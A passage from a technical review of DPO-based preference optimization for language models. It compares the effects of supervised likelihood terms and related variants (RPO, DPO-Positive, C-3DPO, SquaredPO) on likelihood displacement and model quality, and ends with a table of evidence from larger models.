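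These results don't establish that pessimism helps when combined with the noise and length terms. The combined runs used an η of 0.0005, a tenth of the value in the runs that tested pessimism alone, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the noise and length terms together without pessimism. Those two terms might account for the whole gain. With 805 prompts and scores this low, the sampling error is around 0.9 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Flipping a quarter of the labels even raised the pessimistic method's score.

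### The supervised term in released models

Developers have used a likelihood term mainly to keep training stable, and their evidence for it is strongest in mathematics. In 2024, Pang and colleagues at Meta introduced Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. In each round, the model writes several worked solutions to each problem and is then trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The loss is the DPO loss plus the length-normalized negative log-likelihood of the correct solution.

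"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" has the largest reported success from adding a likelihood term to DPO. Llama-2-70B-Chat started at 55.6% on grade-school math problems. After one round of training, it scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. The term also trains the model directly on correct solutions, so this comparison doesn't test pessimism. DPO without the term still improved on the starting model, so the result doesn't show a decline under DPO either.

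Meta then added the same kind of term to the DPO stage of Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2. Meta reported that it helped preserve formatting and kept the likelihood of chosen responses from falling. Nvidia added a supervised term when it trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO, after finding that long training improved some benchmark scores but lowered others. Both companies found the term useful in training large models, but neither report isolates its effect on quality.

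A later study at Meta, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that adding the likelihood term made no difference. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems and generated new responses either at every step or every few steps. They say the term didn't help because the likelihood of chosen responses wasn't falling much anyway. They also warn that a length-normalized version can favour short responses.

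Generating new responses during training had a much larger effect than the likelihood term in these experiments. Offline DPO raised Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 53.7%, and online DPO raised it to 58.7%. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled scores were 27.3% for the starting model, 53.2% for offline DPO and 83.1% for online DPO. But online training on general chat prompts alone, with a learned reward model as the judge, lowered Math500 accuracy to 35.0%. New responses fill gaps in coverage only for the prompts and qualities that the judge can assess.

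### Can a likelihood term cure displacement?

Pal and colleagues developed DPO-Positive to target likelihood displacement directly, and used it to train Smaug-72B. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts a penalty from the gap inside the DPO loss whenever the policy makes the chosen response less likely than the reference model does. DPO-Positive can still accept a policy that is worse than the reference model. In the three-response example, the penalty is zero for the policy that splits its probability between a and c.

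Asadi and colleagues' method, C-3DPO, instead discourages the two probabilities in a pair from moving in the same direction. One version is designed to keep their sum constant. If this constraint held exactly in the three-response example, response a would have a probability of 0.9 and c would stay at 0.1. In practice, C-3DPO enforces the constraint only through a small penalty. It scored higher than DPO-Positive on MT-Bench with a 7B Zephyr model, but this test didn't measure how quality changed during training.

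RPO's supervised term always pushes the chosen response up, as Razin and colleagues prove for a single training pair. Whether the response actually becomes more likely depends on the strength of the push. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small training step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

(w + η) · ‖g⁺‖² − w · (g⁺ · g⁻),

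where w is DPO's weight on the pair. If the responses are similar, g⁺ · g⁻ can exceed ‖g⁺‖², and plain DPO then lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. Suppose it is 10% larger. At the start of training w is 0.5, so η has to exceed 0.05 to prevent a fall, which is ten times the value that Liu and colleagues used. At η = 0.005, the chosen response keeps losing probability until the model is 95% confident in the recorded preference.

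A large enough η would fix displacement in this narrow sense, but it would also pull the model towards imitation. Asadi and colleagues observed that raising the chosen response's probability doesn't always produce the best model, and that the best results usually come with a rise in the probability of some unseen responses. A likelihood term can't distinguish a harmful unseen response from a better one.

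*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the penalty on drift instead of adding a supervised term. Its method, SquaredPO, was more robust to overoptimization than DPO when used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. This supports a link between preventing displacement and preserving quality, at least for one method on one task.

### Evidence from larger models

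Few of these experiments used models with more than 8 billion parameters, and most of those that did either tested other variants or didn't compare results with and without the added term.

| Model | Parameters | Change to DPO | Comparison with plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 13B | VPO | Accuracy during training, by VPO's developers |
| OLMo | 13B | C-3DPO | Quality of finished models |
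| Yi | 34B | PEPO | Win rates |
| Llama 2 chat | 70B | Likelihood term | Accuracy after one round |
| Smaug | 72B | DPO-Positive | Not a controlled test of the term at this size |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | Supervised term | No isolated test |
| Llama 3 | Up to 405B | Likelihood term | No isolated test |

Only the VPO experiment in the table both tracked a decline under DPO and tested one of the pessimistic objectives against it. None of the χPO experiments used a model with more than 8B parameters. Larger Pythia models degraded less than smaller ones, so results at 3B or 8B may overstate how much protection a much larger model needs.
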